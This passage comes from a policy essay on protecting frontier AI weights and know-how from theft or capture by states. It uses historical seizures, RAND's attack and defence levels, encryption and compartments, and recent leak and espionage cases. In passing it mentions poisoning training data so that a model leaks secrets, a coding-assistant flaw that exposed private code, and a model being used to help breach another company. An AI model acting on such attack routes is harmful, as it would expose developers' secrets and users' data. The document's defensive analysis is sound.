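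The reviewers also had trouble determining what had been on the aircraft. The inventory the crew left in Japan was incomplete, and the reviewers learned of some items only when the plane came home. The computers held unlisted files and probably recoverable pieces of deleted files. The reviewers recommended making an exact copy of every disk and keeping it on the ground, so that next time someone could look up what had been lost.

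Even so, the reviewers rated the overall damage to American signals intelligence against China as low, and the damage to tactical work as medium. The keys caused little trouble because within 15 hours of the landing the United States had replaced all of them except one worldwide key for satellite navigation. By contrast, nobody had designed the signals software with capture in mind, so its secrecy depended on the crew destroying it in time. The reviewers wanted future systems built on the assumption that an enemy would get them.

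Unencrypted model weights are much more like that software than like a cipher machine. Their value is in the file itself, and once someone else has a copy, the owner can't make it worthless by changing a daily setting.

### Iran's nuclear archive, 2018

On the night of 31 January 2018, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took a large part of the archive of Iran's former nuclear weapons programme. Israeli officials later told reporters that the team cut into the safes with torches and had about six and a half hours before the guards arrived. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the haul weighed half a ton and consisted of 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs.

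The agents took originals, so Iran presumably knew by morning which safes were empty, although Israel said nothing in public until 30 April. Iran called the documents fakes. Nearly everything known about the raid comes from Israel, which had an interest in how the story sounded. However, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, followed up leads from the material and pressed Iran for access to undeclared sites.

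The operation was useful for assessment and for making a case to other governments, but it denied Iran very little. By most accounts the organised weapons effort had stopped in 2003, many of the people who did the work were still in Iran, and no one could tell from the empty safes whether someone had scanned the papers years before.

### What a count can prove

Physical stocks can be checked against a total, so a historian can tell that Alsos did not recover five of Heisenberg's uranium cubes and about 49 tons of Belgian ore.

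Files have no such total. A captor who takes every disk in a building can't tell from the disks whether there is another copy in a different city or in an employee's house. The owner may know little more, as the Pueblo and EP-3 cases showed. An AI developer can track access better than a ship's crew could, because its computers can log every read of the weights and send the log elsewhere in real time. But an intruder who controls the systems may be able to alter the log, and a log started this year won't include copies made last year.

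### The time it takes to copy a model

Developers mostly do not publish the size of their best models, so the following numbers are only an illustration. A model with two trillion *parameters*, or weights, stored at one byte each would fill a file of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing the bits by the connection speed gives the time to copy the file. A second column gives the number of complete copies that could be sent in ten days, the time Lansdale's trucks needed to move the ore from Stassfurt.

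| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Copies in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | About 44 hours | 5 |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 4.4 hours | 54 |
| 10 gigabits per second | About 27 minutes | 540 |

The slowest of these is an ordinary home or small-office connection. Over the fastest, the Pueblo's crew could have sent the whole file in the time they spent hitting circuit boards. Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the transfer times. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that compression shortens them.

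The hypothetical model's 2-terabyte file fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. By comparison, the 183 discs in Iran's archive would have held about 128 gigabytes if full, a sixteenth as much, and a team of agents needed most of a night to get at them.

A developer can slow theft by narrowing its outgoing connections. At 1 megabit per second, the file would take about 185 days to leave. The same limit makes it harder for the developer to evacuate its own weights in an emergency, which is a good reason to put a second copy somewhere safe beforehand. But the developer would then have to guard that copy too, and a denial operation would have to find it.

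### What the captor of a data centre would hold

Suppose soldiers did capture a frontier developer's data centre with the building intact. The Stassfurt comparison works well for the chips, which would be the bulkiest part of what they captured. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200-generation chips weighs roughly 1.4 tons, so a site with 100,000 such chips would have nearly 2,000 tons of racks, about twice the weight of the Stassfurt ore and much more fragile. Chips can run anyone's software, so they would be worth taking even if the captor recovered no files. The captor would still need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people who could keep the machines working.

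Weights are nearly the opposite. They have no mass but are useless without chips. Just holding the hypothetical 2-terabyte model in memory would take at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes each, the size of Nvidia's B200. Any government and many companies could obtain that many. Running thousands of copies at once, to write software or search for security flaws, takes thousands of chips, so a captor could run only as many copies as its own chips allow.

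Disks seized from a data centre might be useless to the captor if they are *encrypted*. Encryption scrambles data with a key, so that without the key the data looks like random noise. With modern methods and a properly chosen key, no known technique recovers the contents by guessing. The EP-3 reviewers already considered encryption a promising way to make a captured laptop useless.

Encryption also makes emergency destruction easier, because wiping every copy of the key has the same effect as wiping all the data it protects. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, and nobody has to physically destroy the drives. Wiping the key is also the only form of denial that works on stolen copies whose location nobody knows, provided that the thief took them in encrypted form.

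### Who holds the keys

A developer that wipes every copy of the encryption key also destroys its own model, unless it has unencrypted weights somewhere else, so it has to keep at least one copy of the key out of the captor's reach. Joliot-Curie needed a ship to get France's heavy water to Britain in 1940, but a key is small enough to send abroad in a text message. A careful owner would store a copy abroad long before any emergency.

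Data centres usually keep their keys in a *hardware security module*, a sealed device that uses the keys on behalf of other machines without handing them over. The stricter grades are built to erase their keys when someone opens the case. The device can also be set up to depend on a service at another site, so that machines that have lost contact with the service or been tampered with get no key when they restart.

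A prisoner may also reveal a key under questioning, as Wirtz revealed where the uranium was buried. Splitting the key among, say, five people in different places, so that any three can rebuild it, prevents any one prisoner from handing it over. If a cloud company holds its customer's keys, a government with power over that company may be able to obtain them without sending soldiers.

None of this protects weights that are in use. Chips need unencrypted weights to run a model, so a data centre that is running one holds them in working memory. Cutting the power clears that memory quickly, which makes the main switch a reasonable means of emergency destruction, but only if someone reaches it before the captors do. A captor who arrived without warning, or who had people inside, might keep the machines running and try to copy the weights.

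*Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap. The processor keeps the data encrypted everywhere outside a protected zone, so even the people who operate the machine can't read it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty people from industry, government and civil society which steps would do most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module designed for weights ranked eighth. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, though the ranking came from the people they consulted. Because the ranking covers what to build next, it suggests that developers can't yet rely on either technology. A captor in 2026 would probably find the disks well protected, but the memory of the running machines less so.

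### How long a captured model keeps its value

In Sicily in 1943, the Germans captured a month's list of keys for an American field cipher machine. The list had been in force for two weeks, so they could read everything for the remaining two. Captured model weights keep working indefinitely, although other people's models improve in the meantime.

The lag between open-weight and closed models is the simplest measure of how quickly captured weights lose their advantage, because anyone can download open-weight models for free. In recent years, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by a few months to about a year. If that lag holds, someone who captured the weights of the best closed model available to the public today could download a model about as good within a year or so.

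This may understate what a capture is worth. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and a captor would target those. The lag depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and they might well stop in a crisis bad enough for one state to seize another's data centre. It also depends on how much open-weight developers learn from the outputs of closed models, which the owners of those models are trying to prevent.

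Better training methods also reduce the value of the weights over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that improved methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold a year, much faster than the halving every eight months measured for 2012 to 2023. At the newer rate, a model that took $100 million of computing to train could be matched for about $41 million six months later and about $17 million after a year. These figures are averages from a noisy estimate, and only a developer that has the newer methods gets the savings.

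By the same figures, a developer that lost its weights but kept its engineers, code and chips could train a replacement for less than the original cost. Destroying or seizing only the weights would probably delay it by the length of a training run, which is weeks or months.

A captured model keeps its abilities as it ages, although the captor's lead over everyone else fades. A model that can find flaws in old software can still find them two years later in any system that nobody has repaired, so the capture might stay useful for a long time to a state with no good model of its own. The captor can also study, at leisure and in private, a system that the original owner's customers may still be using. The Pueblo's November keys were also out of date, but the NSA still had to treat every message sent under them as compromised.

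The pace of AI development also affects planning. George Marshall wrote to Eisenhower about TICOM in August 1944, and the first team left England in April 1945. The Germans' codebreaking files lost little of their value in those eight months. After eight months of planning, an AI model that had been the best in the world might well be no better than one anybody could download. A target list for AI would therefore have to name the places where developers train new models and the people who train them, without specifying which model the team would find.

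## What security experts judge a state could take

No army has captured a frontier AI developer, so there is no record of what a state would get from one. The best substitute is the judgement of people who attack and defend computer systems for a living, which RAND has collected twice. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers the theft of model weights and sets out two scales, one for attackers and one for defences. The second study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026), applies both scales to training know-how.

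### Five sizes of attack

*Operational capacity* (OC) rates an attack by the people, time and money behind it. One country's attacks can fall at different levels, because a state that can mount the largest operations will also run many small ones. *Security levels* (SL) rate defences on a matching scale, so a system at SL3 should be able to stop attacks at OC3.

| Level | Size of the attack | Typical attacker |
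|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security skills, a few days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists of various kinds, a year, up to $10 million | Leading state hacking groups and many intelligence agencies |
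| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few top priorities |

RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. They reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets, using techniques years ahead of anything public and infrastructure that took decades to build.

The defences get stricter at each level. At SL2, weights sit only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, authorised staff can use them only through software designed to make copying hard. SL4 adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave, and SL5 moves any weights not in production use onto a network with no outside connection. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

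A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most OC4 attacks, but SL5 means only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system stops most OC5 attacks. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Alsos had 114 members at the end, which would put it at about OC4 by headcount. But it depended on armies that already controlled the territory, and the scale does not include armies. An OC5 operation would have a thousand people, roughly one battalion.

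### How RAND collected the judgements

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security officials, security specialists from industry and senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers listed 38 routes by which an attacker might get closer to a model's weights, and the experts estimated how likely each size of attack was to succeed by each route. They scored the chance of success from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

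These RAND scores are for attacks on an average technology company with ordinary security. An attack succeeds if it brings the thief one useful step closer to the weights, even if the thief is still far from obtaining them. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk. Each score covers a single operation, so a persistent attacker has a better chance of succeeding. At a score of 3, or roughly even odds, four independent attempts would give a 94 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5⁴). Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the company.

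In 2025 RAND asked twenty experts about know-how. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May, and ten filled in worksheets remotely. The experts answered yes or no to whether each route was feasible at each size of attack, and RAND converted the totals into scores on a five-point scale. RAND then compared these scores with the experts' ratings of the defences to find levels that were too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts at more length.

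The resulting list has 44 routes in nine categories, which range from running unauthorised code to human intelligence, physical access and attacks through suppliers. It carries over 38 routes from the weights study, some with changes, and adds six:

- information that former employees take with them
- *elicitation*, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
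- hidden cameras and microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

These are careful guesses that nobody has checked against outcomes. Checking would be hard because failed thefts rarely become public and successful ones may go unnoticed. The panels were also small. Only one of the twenty people in the second study listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the panel knew more about stealing secrets than about which secrets matter. In the first study, most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, and it overruled experts who called an attack infeasible if there were recorded cases of it.

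The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers but much less about OC4 and OC5, the levels relevant to states. They also differed widely on physical access and human intelligence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not publish the scores for each route, so readers can't see how close they were.

RAND thinks its 2024 scores may be too low, since many of the national security experts said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. There is also some reason to suspect the scores are too high, because Dan Lahav, a co-author of the 2024 report, co-founded a company that sells security assessments to AI developers.

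### Armed break-in and military takeover

Two of RAND's routes resemble what Alsos did. In an *armed break-in*, trained people who are prepared to use violence break into a site. In a *military takeover*, a military force seizes the site. The table compares the 2024 scores for these routes with those for some quieter ones.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
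| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Walking in or otherwise reaching the machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bribery and willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The experts gave the most capable states a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success with soldiers, 60 to 80 per cent with an armed break-in, and over 80 per cent with a bribe. The estimate for soldiers is probably lowest because states would be unwilling to send them. Any major power could overwhelm the guards at an office park, but using troops to do it in another major power's territory would start a war. RAND's score doesn't separate a state's ability to carry out an attack from its willingness to do so.

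This limits how well the score applies to a repeat of Alsos. By 1945 the Allies were at war and held most of the towns they needed, so willingness was no obstacle. In such a war, the chance of taking a data centre would depend on where the front line was, and a score of 2 would be of little use in estimating it.

A government can also try to change other states' willingness to steal or sabotage AI assets. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national policy for deterring such acts as the most important measure, ahead of every technical protection.

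The 2024 scores also mostly assume a foreign state trying to copy the weights secretly. RAND notes that companies will find it significantly harder to protect themselves in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state at home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give one example of a military takeover, and it was domestic. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country. Soldiers who enter a data centre will probably belong to the government that already controls the territory.

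RAND uses these scores to assign protections to security levels, generally placing each one at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the relevant route. Protection against gunmen therefore starts at SL4 and protection against an army at SL5. A company at SL3 would have locked or guarded data centres, but its defences would not be meant to stop gunmen or an army.

Even SL5 mostly adds more guards, closer supervision and more inspections, which would do little to stop a battalion. The SL5 measure that would still help after the guards were defeated is the ban on back-up methods of recovering encryption keys, which makes wiping the keys permanent.

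### Recruits, former employees and talkative ones

In the 2024 scores, bribery was a strong route for attackers at OC3 and above but almost hopeless for a lone hacker. Experts in the 2026 study instead rated human intelligence threats highly feasible at every level, including OC1. They singled out several routes open to the weakest attackers: former employees, tricks played on staff, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software. These routes work mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so the attacker doesn't need much skill.

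The two panels' answers don't show that recruiting became easier in two years. One panel was asked for probabilities and the other for yes-or-no answers. The questions also concerned different assets. Someone bribed to steal weights has to get terabytes past monitoring, while someone selling a training method only has to describe it.

Former employees can give away secrets without doing anything hostile. They carry what they know to the next job, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that many may not realise that some of it is secret. A company can remind them of their contracts and collect their laptops, but they will still remember what they learned there.

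An attacker can elicit information from current employees by asking questions that seem like ordinary professional interest. AI researchers go to conferences, like to discuss their work, and don't always know which details their employer regards as secret. Moe Berg tried this at dinner with Heisenberg in Zurich, though a state today would send someone who knew the subject.

Someone who thinks they are talking with a colleague has much less reason to withhold information than a captured scientist does.

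Some other low-tech methods work very well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 test in which hired testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around offices at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them in under fifteen minutes.

A state that wants to use a rival's know-how can therefore get it more easily by recruiting the rival's staff than by a field seizure. A handful of recruits could bring out methods without a war and perhaps without the rival noticing. But recruiting them wouldn't deny the rival that know-how, because their former colleagues would remain and know the same things. Only a seizure takes those people away too, and even in 1945 it worked as well as it did mainly because there were so few people to take.

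### Why weights can stay in one place and know-how can't

Weights are easier to defend because they are large and hardly anyone needs to read all of them. Staff can send a model questions without reading its weights, and most researchers who want to modify it can work through restricted software. A company can therefore keep the files on a few machines and watch those machines closely. RAND chose to study weights first partly for this reason. It noted that a model's architecture, the layout of its layers and connections, is much harder to guard because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many engineers need it.

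Brass-Gershovich and colleagues generalise this into six properties of an insight, their word for a piece of know-how. Four of these properties affect how hard an insight is to protect.

An insight's size, the number of people who need it for their work, and the medium it is kept in all affect how it could be stolen. A trick that takes three sentences to explain leaks more easily than a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. A method that every engineer has to apply gives a spy more people to approach. Whether the insight exists in code, slides, documents or memory determines how a thief would go about getting it.

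Observability is whether outsiders can detect a secret from the product. Customers can't see a subtle change to the training process, but once a company released models that reason step by step before answering, outsiders knew that the approach worked. Similarly, the fact that an atomic bomb could be built was among the Manhattan Project's most valuable secrets until the bomb's first use revealed it in August 1945.

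The remaining two properties affect how valuable a stolen insight is. Transferability is how well it works on other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before others surpass it or discover it themselves. A thief would want insights that are small, widely known inside the company, transferable and long-lived, and many seem to fit that description. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

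Protecting know-how requires protecting the weights first, because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. A company may still aim for different security levels, such as SL4 for weights and SL2 for know-how, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

### Compartments

If know-how can't be kept in one secure place, the fallback is to make sure that no single theft gets all of it. *Compartmentalisation* does this by dividing secrets into groups and giving people access only to the groups they need. The experts in the 2026 study strongly agreed that it is the foundation for protecting insights.

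Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company that has found a much cheaper training recipe. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At SL1, the company encrypts and logs the traffic, but someone who steals any employee's password can still open the recipe.

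At SL2, Dr. Chen's manager has to ask the other team's leader, who sends her a summary. At SL3, each team's secrets have a code word and an access list, and teams share summaries through a monitored channel that triggers an alert the first time anyone uses it. At SL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

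At SL5, a staff member who needs information about the recipe doesn't know who works on it. Her request goes through administrators who may not see the technical content, and two people carry the approved summary to her on a storage device. A spy in her position would get only that summary, and a foreign service that wanted everything would need a separate operation for each compartment.

The story is told from the security officer's side. Dr. Chen has to rely on a summary by people who know little about her work to decide what data to collect, and she can't tell what they left out. Researchers often find useful things by seeing results they had no formal need to know. Compartments prevent those discoveries, and leave no record of which ones were lost.

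AI tools also make it harder to keep teams' work separate, because a coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may show one team's methods to another. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that let attackers extract source code and passwords from private projects. The SL4 list bars staff who work on sensitive insights from using assistants that run on an outside company's servers. A frontier developer can run its own assistant, but if it trains that model on everything the company has written, the model could reveal any team's work to staff on other teams.

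AI agents might also make compartments easier to maintain. A developer could give each copy of a model access to only one compartment, and a copy can't be bribed. Whether this helps will depend on what the developer trained the model on.

### The top level and wartime Los Alamos

At SL4 the rules for protecting know-how begin to affect employees' private lives. Staff need approval for foreign travel and must report relationships that might expose them to pressure. They leave their phones outside secure rooms and are searched when they leave. The company circulates slightly different versions of its secrets so that it can trace a leak, and requires people in powerful positions to take holidays so that whoever fills in may notice anything odd.

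SL5 goes further:

- The most sensitive work happens only in isolated, shielded buildings that meet the standard American intelligence agencies use for their own secure facilities.
- Only people with a government clearance or something equivalent can see certain insights, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals.
- Nobody works remotely, and nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments at once.
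- The company restricts travel and may require staff to live on or next to the site.

Los Alamos had much of this security. The laboratory was on a remote mesa in New Mexico, behind fences and guards, and the scientists lived there with their families. Army censors read the mail, and residents could not travel freely. Groves and Oppenheimer chose the site in November 1942, and scientists began arriving the following spring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company starting now could need years to build such facilities, get them officially approved and obtain security clearances for the staff.

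The main difference between Los Alamos and SL5 is that SL5 calls for strict compartments inside the isolated site. Groves divided the Manhattan Project so that people knew little more than their own jobs required, a rule he called "the very heart of security" in his memoir. Oppenheimer persuaded him to relax it inside Los Alamos, where scientists with the right badge could talk across divisions and attend a regular colloquium on the whole problem. Isolation made this easier to accept, since people who knew a lot were less of a risk if they couldn't leave freely.

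The evidence that compartments slowed the wartime work is mostly anecdotal. The physicist Richard Feynman, who supervised a group of young soldiers doing calculations on punched-card machines, recalled in a 1975 talk that nobody had told them what the numbers were for. After he got permission to explain, they began inventing better methods and working nights. They had taken nine months to finish three problems, and now finished nine in three months. Part of this ninefold speed-up probably came from learning to run several problems through the machines at once, not from the explanation.

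Feynman also said that staff at Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site, knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. Nobody had told them that far less can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. The physicist Emilio Segrè spotted the problem on a visit. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned after about six weeks in 1943, largely over the security rules.

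Groves, by contrast, thought compartments made the project more efficient by making people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. Nobody ran the project both ways, so we can't measure which view was right. Still, the men responsible for the hardest part of the design evidently thought they needed open discussion, and Groves allowed it even though he had strong reasons to refuse.

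The openness inside Los Alamos gave a spy, Fuchs, access to its secrets. A rule excluding foreign nationals, like the one at SL5, would have kept him out. It would also have excluded Peierls and Frisch, who came with the same British mission, but not Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Americans who also passed secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos. Strict compartments would have limited what each spy could learn, but might have delayed the bomb.

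### Where the experts disagreed

In the 2026 study, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded buildings, soundproof rooms and protection against stray electronic signals were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought these measures essential against a state.

Past cases lend some support to the intelligence side. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which the Americans did not find until 1952. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of everyday objects such as a crisp packet, which vibrate slightly when someone talks nearby.

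RAND's own 2024 scores support a reasonable objection to spending heavily on shielding. The experts gave even the most capable state attackers (OC5) only about even odds of learning anything useful from stray signals, and much better odds with a bribe. Shielding therefore adds little protection if a company's staff remain easy to recruit. But RAND also stresses that the routes are independent, so closing the easy ones leaves the hard ones open. A company could address both concerns by closing the easy routes first and adding the costly physical measures last.

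Experts had similar disagreements about weights in 2024. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and whether capping the rate at which data leaves would cripple normal use.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts on both sides of the argument generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it would place a heavy burden on research. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified that burden.

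Whether compartments are worthwhile depends largely on how much they slow research and how long the secrets stay valuable. If they slowed a developer's research by a quarter, it would lose three months of progress every year. That may be acceptable for a company two years ahead of a rival that is ready to steal, but a company only a few months ahead could lose its lead. An insight that others will rediscover within weeks is hardly worth compartmentalizing. But the buildings and clearances take years, so a company can't wait until it has a longer-lasting insight to start on them.

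## What has leaked from AI developers so far

Few cases of people taking information from AI developers are public, and most involve methods, internal conversations or the answers that models give to customers. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights.

### Weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case up to December 2025, and none has surfaced since. Weights have, however, been leaked to the public. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the French developer Mistral then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of one of its older models. Both leaks became known because the leakers published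 the files, which an intelligence service would have no reason to do.

Companies also sometimes keep quiet about break-ins they do notice. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual and had taken no customer data. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024.

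Several incidents in 2026 came closer to frontier models. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, outsiders reached the model on the day of its release through access Anthropic had given a contractor. They did not get its weights, but they could use it, which may be enough for someone who only wants to attack a piece of software.

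In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Anthropic's model Claude to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which companies invite outsiders to find and report flaws (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). An attack by three people would be small on RAND's scale, somewhere between OC2 and OC3. An attacker who gets into a company's systems would still have more to do to reach its model weights.

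Then in October criminals broke into Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they got in twice, the second time through a cloud provider that hosted the firm's development machines. They took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". The breaches became public because Fireworks had to warn its customers.

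How reassuring the lack of a confirmed weight theft is depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has already copied some company's frontier weights. If 90 per cent of such thefts would become public, the absence of a public case should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent. If only 20 per cent would, it should lower the estimate only to about 44 per cent.

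Those numbers are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth. The owner of copied weights still has them, the thief stays silent, and a company with investors and regulators has reasons not to announce a loss. A firm that offered a stolen model to customers would probably get caught, because people could compare its answers with the original's. Outsiders couldn't do this if a state ran the model only on its own machines.

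### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop ten professionals or a disgruntled employee. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

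Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint, although outside assessors can miss weaknesses as easily as defences. The objection concerns RAND's methods more than its findings, because Anthropic's own August risk report reached much the same conclusion. In it, Anthropic said its current safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders or states using chains of *zero-days* (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard.

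Neither company immediately responded when Reuters asked about the report. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had told the Financial Times that it treated protecting its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive material, though she accepts that this could slow their research. She wants the government to share classified threat assessments with them. Anne Neuberger, formerly of the NSA and the White House, said the companies could do a lot more and the government should require it.

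On 2 December, in the same week, the NSA warned that recent discoveries by AI companies threatened some of the encryption now in use. A mathematical method may run to only a few pages, far less than a weights file, so limits on outgoing data would not catch someone taking it. A company would have to guard it like a training method, by controlling who knows it.

### Insiders

In the best-documented theft, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI supercomputers between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The pages covered the design of Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. During this time he was negotiating with one Chinese start-up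 and founding another. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would appear to be at work.

Google questioned Ding in December 2023 about a separate upload, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the material. The company reviewed his past network activity and found the earlier copying only after it learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a start-up. By then, about nineteen months had passed since the copying began. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, rejecting his lawyers' argument that the documents could hardly be secret when thousands of employees could read them. The argument still shows how little compartmentalisation there was.

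Other cases have been disputes between companies. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. According to the complaint, xAI found the copying in its security logs after he had resigned. A judge temporarily barred him from working on similar technology at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain its trade secrets. A judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to refile, because it described the employees' actions but not OpenAI's. This is a common difficulty with know-how, because it is much easier to prove that someone took a file than that their new employer used it.

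The most recent case is an allegation that has not yet been tried in court. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined the company in July 2025, near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with secretly intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets.

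Prosecutors then alleged that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought his wife and infant son business-class tickets home (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). They also said that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). By late November he was free on bond, and his lawyer said that he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

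*Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) suggests that this may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm. However, the case has not gone to trial, so "confirmed" is too strong, and Ding had already been convicted of economic espionage. The alleged use of hidden microphones is new among these cases, and RAND had added them to its list of routes only shortly before. The British had used the same method at Farm Hall.

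The companies have started to behave more like targets of espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI screens off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Meta houses its leading AI researchers in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own employees. It told investors in its stock market listing documents that people using false identities had been applying for its jobs.

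### Distillation

The largest documented transfer of capability happened through requests to the models themselves. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since late 2024 these firms had sent millions of requests to American models and collected billions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

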